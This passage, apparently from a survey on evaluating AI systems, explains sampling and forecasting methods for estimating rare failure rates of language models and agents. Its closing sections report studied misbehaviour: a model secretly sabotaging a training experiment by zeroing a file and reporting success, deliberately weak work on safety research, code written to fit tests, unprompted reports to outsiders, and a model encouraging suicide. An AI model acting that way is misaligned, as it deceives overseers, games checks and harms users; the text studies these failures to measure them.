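With an uneven sample, the raw share of failures is misleading. Under the Neyman plan, the small stratum produces about 69 failures and the large one about one, so 7% of all tests fail, nearly 12 times the true rate. Weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of traffic gives the right answer, 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.6%.

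Those weights come from usage data, and more testing can't correct errors in them. If the small stratum actually has 2% of traffic, the overall rate is 1.1%. But a developer who has measured each stratum separately can recalculate the overall rate whenever the traffic changes, without running new tests.

The best sampling plan for estimating the overall failure rate can be poor for comparing strata. The evaluator would have to give the small stratum 99.6% of the tests to measure both strata's failure rates to within the same number of percentage points, but only 0.1% to measure each rate to within the same fraction of its value. The second share is so small because the large stratum's 0.1% failure rate takes far more tests to measure this way than the small stratum's 50% rate.

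Neyman allocation can also neglect small groups. If a language had 0.1% of traffic and a 1% failure rate, it would get about three of 1,000 tests, and passing all three would not rule out a failure rate of 60%. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) therefore recommends a minimum number of tests for every stratum. It also accounts for cost by making each stratum's share of the tests proportional to W_h · S_h / √c_h, where c_h is the cost of one test in stratum h. If a lawyer had to check every answer in the small stratum in the earlier example, making each test there 25 times as expensive, its best share would fall from 14% to about 3%.

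### Choosing strata and guessing their failure rates

Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. Estimating them from a small pilot test can badly misallocate the remaining tests. A stratum with a 2% failure rate has an 82% chance of passing all ten tests in a pilot. If it does, its estimated S_h is zero and the formula gives it no further tests.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%, in which the stratum with the lowest rate made up half of all cases. Using pilot results in this way gave a mean squared error between 3.8 and 38 times that of the ideal allocation, depending on the number of tests. Dividing the tests equally among the strata gave a mean squared error at most 1.5 times that of the ideal.

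Their own method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Before each test, it draws a plausible value for each stratum's variance, given the results so far. It then tests the stratum where one more result would reduce the overall variance most if those values were right. A stratum with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so a few lucky early results don't exclude it for long. On a set of real online comments, where a classifier's error rate ranged from 2.1% to 31.2% between strata, the method stayed within about 8% of the ideal, while dividing the tests equally stayed within about 21%. An evaluator who knows little about the strata therefore loses fairly little by testing them equally.

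Strata can be based on automatic scores instead of topics or languages. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a program score every answer, sorted the answers into ten groups by score, and chose some from each group for people to check. On three datasets of human preferences between answers, sampling without the score groups gave between 7% and 62% more squared error than sampling each group in proportion to its size, for the same number of human labels.

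Using the scores to decide which groups got extra labels was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the program scored every answer in the top group as almost certainly supported by the cited evidence, so the method cut that group's quota from 25 labels to five. People found that the evidence supported only 77% of those answers. Sampling plans that rely on an automatic judge's scores can therefore collect the fewest labels where its high-confidence scores are wrong.

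In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model to predict which questions a larger one would struggle with. The smaller model answered each question ten times, and the more its answers differed in meaning, the harder they assumed the question to be. Grouping questions this way reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28% on four benchmarks. Their formula limits how much the smaller model can affect the allocation of tests, since no group can get more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another.

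These savings are smaller than in the two-stratum example because failure rates differ less between the strata. Savings also shrink if the strata are too broad. If the 1% of traffic that fails half the time were part of a stratum with 10% of traffic, Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4.5.

Finding new failures is a different goal from measuring their rate. Broadwater and Broadwater use the results of a few initial runs, and similarities between prompts, to look for prompts that haven't failed yet but are likely to fail in further runs. This is a sensible way to find failures on a limited budget, but the share of failures in such a sample doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

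### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same idea from strata to individual prompts. The evaluator draws prompts from a distribution Q that favours likely failures, then weights each result by how common the prompt is in use, D(x), relative to how often Q selects it:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · D(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it succeeds. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q has some chance of selecting every prompt that can fail.

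For example, a maths problem might have a blank for a number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. If the model fails half the time when the number is 37 and never otherwise, its failure rate is 0.5%. If the evaluator uses 37 in half of 1,000 tests, about 250 fail. Each failure is given a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 to correct for testing 37 more often, so the estimate is 250 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. The variance of this estimate is about 66 times lower than if all numbers were equally likely to be tested.

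The method is less stable when Q is wrong. Suppose the model also fails occasionally on other numbers, and the tests catch one such failure. If half of the tests used other numbers, that failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 0.5% to 0.7%. If only 1% of the tests did, it would have a weight of 99 and raise the estimate to about 10%. With so few of these tests, the evaluator would usually see no such failure and report a rate that is slightly too low, but would occasionally see one and report a rate that is far too high.

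A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the tests from ordinary use. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, or 10 if λ is 10%. DNV, a company that certifies the safety of industrial systems, recommends this mixture for testing drones and cars in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It first uses a statistical model to find situations where failures are likely, such as combinations of speed and distance at which a car can't brake in time. It then tests those situations more heavily and uses the weighted results to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound depends on a realistic simulator and correct assumptions about operating conditions.

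Even with safeguards, the weights can make estimates unstable. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that an estimate's variance can be infinite without safeguards, and that a finite variance doesn't guarantee stable results from a limited number of tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried individual weights before turning to strata, and found them no better than random sampling. When the smaller model was confident about a question that was difficult for the larger one, the question was rarely selected but had a very large weight when it was.

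In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) had more success by using past results from many models to predict which questions a new model will get right. Their method mostly selects questions whose outcome is uncertain. It starts from the predicted accuracy and uses weights only to correct the prediction errors, so good predictions keep the weighted quantities small. The method matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions, and its estimate remains correct on average even if the predictions are poor.

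However, its confidence intervals rely on an approximation for large samples. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple interval that is valid for any sample size, but its margin of error with 1,200 questions was 157 percentage points. The method also measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which may differ from what users ask.

### Learning where a model fails

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on the arithmetic templates in which a few numbers caused most of the failures that remained after voting. They learned Q with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a distribution towards the cases that fail:

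1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of between 500 and 100,000 problems, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. Weight each failure by D(x)/Q(x), and for each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures with each value.
4. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards that share. If the batch contained no failures, change nothing.
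5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, which gets a share of 10%, 30% or 50%.
7. Draw any further tests needed from this mixture and calculate the weighted failure rate.

In the coffee template, 86% of Qwen's failures had one cup of water, a value that appears in 6.7% of problems. If each batch showed the same 86%, the probability of drawing that value would rise to about 15% after one round and 58% after ten. After the first round, Q gives some values extra probability, so without the weighting in step 3 the method would exaggerate their share of the failures.

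The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the fruit-harvesting template with 16 votes per problem, where practically all of its failures had the same two numbers. With eight votes, its failures were less concentrated and the saving was only a factor of 2.75. Across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes with an original share of 10%, the median saving was a factor of about 2.8. Apart from the largest, no saving exceeded a factor of about 17, and a few combinations saved nothing.

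The savings may be smaller in practice. Kim and colleagues compared sampling plans using stored answers to every problem. They chose the best batch size after seeing the results, and left out any plan whose confidence intervals didn't contain the true failure rate about as often as they should, which can't be checked without knowing the true rate.

Still, the method can distinguish models that an ordinary test can't. On a template about fish, with 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate:

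| Model | Estimated failure rate | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0254% | 0.0235% to 0.0273% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0328% | 0.0312% to 0.0345% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0614% | 0.0599% to 0.0629% |

A test of 1,000 problems would most likely show no failures for gpt-oss or Gemini and none or one for Qwen. Each estimate in the table used a million tests. A million random tests would also have separated Qwen from the other two models, but the intervals for gpt-oss and Gemini would have overlapped slightly.

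The cross-entropy method has trouble starting when failures are very rare. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that ten batches of 1,000 problems contain no failures, in which case Q never changes. The method can also have trouble when failures lie in several separate regions, which *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) identifies as a cause of unstable estimates. Kim and colleagues' version adjusts each blank separately, so if a model failed on 2 × 7 and 5 × 9, the method would also test 2 × 9 and 5 × 7 more often, although neither causes a failure.

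### Agents that work in several steps

An agent may make its worst mistakes in a situation it reaches only once in hundreds of runs. An evaluator who can start the agent in that situation doesn't need all the other runs. Bourigault and colleagues developed tail-influence sampling, a method for choosing how many tests to run from each situation to estimate CVaR, the average over the worst runs.

In one experiment, a language model answered a multiple-choice question, stated its confidence and then reviewed its answer up to five times. Each review prompt contained only the question, the current answer, the confidence and an instruction. Ten possible answers at nine confidence levels, plus the starting point, made 91 situations to test for each question.

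The method first runs a small pilot from every situation and uses the results to build a model of the whole process. For each pilot result, it then calculates how much that result would change the estimated CVaR, adding up the effects at every step where the situation can occur. The spread of these effects in situation g is its tail influence, σ_g. Further tests follow a version of Neyman's formula:

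share of tests for g = (1 − λ) · σ_g / Σ σ_j + λ / G

Here G is the number of situations, and λ is the share of tests divided equally among them. Suppose a run is equally likely to pass through situations A and B, and their results have the same mean and variance, but only A can lead to one of the worst outcomes. With λ at 20%, A gets 90% of the tests and B gets 10%. A plan based on how often each situation occurs would give each of them half.

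On CliffWalking, a simulated task in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside a cliff, tail-influence sampling had 41% less squared error than a plan based on visits and 76% less than complete runs with the same amount of testing. It did worse with language models because a small pilot can miss a rare but important result. With six steps, it was worse than dividing the tests equally for two of the six models. Averaging its allocation with one based on visits reduced the squared error for these two models to less than a tenth of the error from equal division.

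The method only works if the agent can be restarted from any point in a run and the same situations recur across runs. That is realistic for a short review process, but most agents carry a long history from step to step, so few of their runs pass through exactly the same situation. An agent that has already sent an email or changed a customer's records is also hard to restart outside a simulation.

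### Prompts that don't fit a template

Speeds, distances and the numbers in a maths problem have known ranges, so a program can vary them and calculate how often each combination should occur. Ordinary requests have no such parameters, so an evaluator can group them by topic or language but can't calculate D(x) for a particular message. Sampling outputs instead of inputs avoids this problem because a language model assigns a probability to every reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to outputs.

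In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tried to represent free text with numbers that a program can vary. Their program draws a short list of random numbers and converts it into a string of words and word fragments, using another language model's vocabulary. To find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies, it keeps the prompts with the worst results after each round and makes small changes to their numbers to produce new ones. If each round kept the worst tenth, a reply bad enough to be kept in the third round would have a probability of about one in 1,000.

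This took as few as 200 tests, but the probability applies only to prompts the program generates, which may look nothing like what people write. The estimates also changed considerably depending on which language model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe the estimates as reference measures for comparing models, not as failure rates in actual use.

If evaluators never sample a region of inputs, failures there don't affect any of these estimates or their confidence intervals, because evaluators calculate both from the sampled cases. For example, an evaluation without code-formatted prompts would miss the misaligned answers that a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave to them.

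Targeted sampling leaves fewer tests drawn from ordinary use, and only those tests offer some protection against failures outside the known weak spots. If an evaluator uses 900 of 1,000 tests on known weak spots and the other 100 find no failures, the failure rate elsewhere could still be as high as about 3%. If all 1,000 tests had been drawn at random from ordinary use and found no failures, that upper limit would be about 0.3%.

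## Can failure rates be forecast before a failure has been seen?

Failure rates can sometimes be forecast before a failure has been seen. A test with no failures can still show how close the riskiest prompts came to failing. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts go wrong when real use includes a kind of prompt that the test lacked. At very low failure rates, an automated judge's mistakes can also outnumber the real failures.

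### A straight line through the ten riskiest prompts

A prompt tried once will almost certainly pass whether its failure probability p(x) is 0.001 or 0.000001. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by measuring p(x), which can be done by sampling many replies to the same prompt. If the failure is one particular sentence, the evaluator can instead calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

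Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A straight line through the probabilities themselves would soon pass 1, but ψ has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.2 for a probability of 0.0001, −1.5 for 0.01 and 0.37 for 0.5.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

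log S(ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b

This is an exponential tail, which has a tail index of zero. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, gives some support for the assumption, but it also allows two other types of tail. Jones and colleagues expect an exponential tail partly by analogy with the power laws that describe how language models improve with training.

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability:

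ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The second result, pₙ, is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts once each and sees no failures. Closer measurement shows that the riskiest prompt has a failure probability of 0.1% and the tenth riskiest 0.01%, with the other eight on a line between them. Roughly one prompt in 1,000 is as risky as the riskiest, and one in 100 is as risky as the tenth.

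The value of −log p is 9.2 for the tenth prompt and 6.9 for the first, so it shrinks by a quarter when prompts become ten times rarer. A straight line in ψ means that it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every further factor of ten. (In the formula, a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4.)

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
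| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Even the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would probably not cause a failure if sent once, but many slightly less risky prompts add to the total risk. On this line, the riskiest 1% of the prompts would produce about 0.52 failures on average if users sent each one once, which means about a 41% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts the aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt has a high failure probability.

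### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers then measured the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with a fixed sentence containing a key fact. They used small groups of requests to forecast the highest probability in groups of 10,000 to 90,000.

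Across all sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. Increasing the test size from 100 requests to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

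The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all requests. A log-normal forecast depends mostly on typical requests, which may not predict the extremes well. The difference between the two methods was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many requests would exceed a given probability, such as 50%. Their method was typically off by a factor of about six, while the log-normal method was off by a factor of about 4,500.

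They also gave Claude ordinary instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their method again had smaller errors than the log-normal on single questions, but the two were about equally accurate when the researchers combined results from ten questions.

Most of the misuse results measure the probability of one fixed sentence per topic. A model can reveal the same fact in other words, so this probability may be far below that of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In some cases, no request in the small group had a failure probability above 50%, but one in the larger group did. The forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

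That test needed 100 to 500 replies per request, and measuring rarer failures takes many more. In the worked example, measuring probabilities of 0.01% to 0.1% would take at least 10,000 replies to each of the 1,000 prompts, or at least 10 million replies. Trying 100,000 new prompts once each would take only 100,000. An evaluator could reduce the number of replies needed for the forecast by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Even so, forecasting from sampled replies makes most sense for systems with millions or billions of uses.

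### Measuring a prompt's failure probability with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes a way to estimate these probabilities with less compute. The researchers sample replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. This is importance sampling applied to replies instead of prompts. Each reply that a judge finds harmful is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies sampled.

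Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives one in five. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. If each of these is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, its weight is 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply.

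A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also makes the weights more uneven and the estimate less stable. Angell and colleagues therefore compared versions of the altered model on a tenth of the prompts and kept the one that best matched the original model's harmful replies. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and reduced the number of samples most where those failures were rare.

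To check the method, the researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. None of the requests used tricks to get around the models' safety training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
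| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single try always used the most likely words, while the 10,000 tries included the usual randomness, so the columns differ in more than the number of tries. Still, two models with the same score on one try can clearly differ after many. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 tries.

Small changes in wording also often changed the estimated failure probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Another model had reworded almost all of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. In a follow-up on 100 requests, with 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the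 same request when it is worded differently.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also had rewordings in the first. The method also didn't extrapolate beyond the measured probabilities, so it couldn't forecast a prompt riskier than any in the first group.

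The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators of closed models usually don't. The tests also covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering, so they didn't include agents or long conversations.

### Earlier work on very small probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an even harder version of the problem, estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from only 65,536 runs of the model. They used tiny language models and inputs of randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words) so that they could check their estimates. The rare event was the model choosing one particular next token. They ran the models on more than four billion random inputs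 to get the true rates for comparison.

One approach searched for inputs that triggered the token and reweighted the results. The other, which needed no such inputs, recorded the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, split each state into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 recorded states into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

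The search methods did better, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because a search can be impractical even when the probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but every output is about equally likely, so its probability is easy to calculate.

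Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined this comparison and found that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the search methods often returned zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

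Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose the penalty for underestimates. They also added a method that approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. With roughly equal penalties, this method was the most accurate on two of the three models and about level with Wu and Hilton's second approach on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the second approach did best because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer that bias, though perhaps not if there is little money for follow-up checks.

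These results come from models with at most four layers. Even the true rates are uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in four billion inputs, which gives a standard error of nearly half the rate. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and warn against using them to certify a model as safe.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies related sampling methods to whole texts. It also examines what the rare outputs look like, which matters to a developer who has to fix a failure as well as estimate its rate.

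### When real use differs from the test

For each topic, Jones and colleagues drew the requests for the test and the forecast from the same pool, which one model had written following one set of instructions. Real users' requests are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' chatbot messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 messages for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

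They trace the errors to three sources. One is the random choice of prompts for the test. With only ten scores, this randomness tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts weren't underestimates.

The forecast can also be wrong because the tail isn't straight. It will be too low if the scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off. In a small test, even the ten highest scores may come from a part of the distribution where the final pattern hasn't begun. A developer can check for this by using 100 of its 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among the other 900. An accurate forecast supports the line only up to about 1,000 prompts, but a poor one is a clear warning that forecasts further out may be wrong too.

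The third source is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose System B's weak subject, Portuguese inheritance law, makes up one prompt in 5,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none on that subject. A forecast based on the tested prompts might then be that the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will fail 2% of the time, when about 20 of the 100,000 will be about inheritance law and all of them will fail. No formula that uses only the tested prompts can detect this, unless their scores carry information about the missing subject.

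People who try to make a model misbehave create the same difficulty, because they change their requests when the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues didn't test this case, but they suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, when the developer can see what people are asking.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the line would predict the highest scores correctly, while discouraging the models from becoming riskier just to fit the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The typical improvement on the toxic messages was much smaller, about a factor of three for one small model. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't solve the original problem for a developer who doesn't know about inheritance law.

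### When the judge's mistakes outnumber the failures

Most failures aren't a fixed sentence, so somebody has to decide which replies count. For large tests, that is usually another language model. If the judge catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good replies. This is what it would do with a million replies:

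| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 good replies | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The measured rate is 0.51%, about 50 times the true rate, and fewer than 2% of the flagged replies are real failures. A perfect system would have a measured rate of 0.50%, so the two systems would look almost the same.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content every day. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags are false. For rare violations, they therefore focus more on false alarms than on missed cases.

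Rearranging the formula gives a standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also discuss for language model judges:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

It works well when failures are common, but in the example the evaluator would need to know f extremely precisely. If people checked 2,000 good replies to estimate f, the standard error would be about 0.16 percentage points, 16 times the failure rate being measured. Reducing that error to a tenth of the failure rate would require checking about 50 million good replies.

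*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the acceptable limit instead of the result, but this has the same weakness. If the developer will accept a true failure rate of one in 10,000, the adjusted limit in the example is 0.509%. That is only 0.009 percentage points above the measured rate expected from a model that never fails, and a small error in f could move the limit by far more.

Having people check only the replies that the judge flagged takes much less work. In the example, checking about 5,090 replies would remove the false alarms and leave 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by r gives the correct total of 100, but r is also hard to measure when failures are rare.

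A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge of agents that handle transactions, and estimates that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Checking flagged cases can't reveal the failures a judge missed, so people have to read a sample of the conversations that passed.

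False alarms also affect counts of prompts with at least one failure. If a judge wrongly flagged one good reply in 7,400, 74% of prompts would have at least one false alarm after 10,000 tries each, the same percentage as was flagged for Llama-3.1-8B. False alarms probably don't explain most of that result, because the same judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of the prompts given to Olmo-3-7B. Even if all those flags were wrong, the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo would be only about one in 50,000. The rate could be higher on Llama, whose replies may be harder to judge.

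Forecasts from the ten highest scores are especially vulnerable to the judge's errors. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a true failure probability below 0.1%, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the replies to ten of them, perhaps because those replies discuss dangerous subjects safely. Those ten prompts will have the highest measured scores, so the line will forecast the judge's mistakes instead of the model's failures. Because only ten prompts determine the line, a person can read all their flagged replies before anyone relies on the forecast.

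## What does searching for the worst case add?

Searching for the worst case can find failures that random tests would take thousands of times longer to find, but it doesn't measure how often a system fails. It asks whether anyone can make the system fail badly, which is a different quantity:

worst case = the largest p(x) among the prompts the search may use

The worst case is the same however often people send the worst prompt because, unlike the average error rate, it doesn't depend on D(x), each prompt's share of use. It does change if the searcher allows stranger prompts. The worst case is 1% for System A and 100% for System B.

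In most searches, a person or program proposes some inputs, runs the system on them and scores each output by how close it came to a failure. The searcher then keeps the most promising inputs, varies them and tries again until something fails or the budget runs out. Like the cross-entropy method, such a search has trouble starting when failures are rare and outputs are scored only as pass or fail.

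### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used failures from earlier in training to find rare failures in finished agents. They worked with simulated agents that either kept a humanoid body standing or drove a car around a track. The typical finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but half-trained versions had fallen much more often. The researchers used those earlier records to train a network to predict the chance of a fall from each starting position. They then drew a batch of starting positions at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeated this until the agent fell.

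| Median or typical number of episodes needed | Random tests | Guided by predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving, to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving, to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

The last two rows are for estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. The predictions reduced the number of tests needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the number needed to measure the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The reduction is smaller for the rate because the tests must cover every region where the agent can fail, while finding a failure requires only one such region. Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate with importance sampling, choosing each starting position with probability proportional to D(x)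 · √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not distinguish between those 36. The version chosen using the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

All of this depends on the finished agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its weaker predecessors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses another method for language models. It trains one model to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour in another, as 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises the work. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce talk, explains that very rare behaviours give this training too little to learn from, so a helper model proposes replies that show the behaviour. If all of the helper's replies do show it,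 a standard lower bound is

log p(x) ≥ average of log[P(y) / q(y)] over the helper's replies y

Here p(y) is the probability of the reply under the tested model, and q(y) is its probability under the helper. If each reply is 1,000 times as likely under the helper, p(x) is at least 0.1%. The bound is above zero even for a prompt that has never produced a failure, so it can show which prompts are getting closer to producing one.

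### Automated auditors

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one language model to look for misbehaviour in another. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language. The auditing model then plays the user, simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach if the first is unproductive. A third model scores the transcript.

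In a first trial with 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic found that models working inside fictional companies sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved.

Average scores for misaligned behaviour in that trial ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a 0-to-1 scale, but these aren't failure rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the set to 181 scenarios, warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

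In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious failures and then measured how often each one recurred. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to a planned training experiment. It secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported the run as a success. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did.

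The fault may not be peculiar to Gemini, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by trying versions of it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail. Even in this exact scenario, 20 runs without secret interference are consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the exploratory tool Petri, measures how often a model shows one named behaviour. It writes many scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour and reports the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. In its reports on ordinary Claude Sonnet models, it measured a 14% rate of deliberately weak work on AI safety research and a 42% rate of writing code to fit the test cases instead of solving the problem. The scenarios were written to tempt the model,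 so these rates would probably be much lower in everyday work. When the researchers repeated each scenario five times, some consistently brought out the behaviour and others consistently didn't, as one would expect if p(x) varies greatly.

Transluce's searches have produced the largest public collection of this kind, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026). *WeirdChat* catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models, each triggered by a single message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. A Qwen model encouraged a seriously ill man to end his life because of what his care cost his family.

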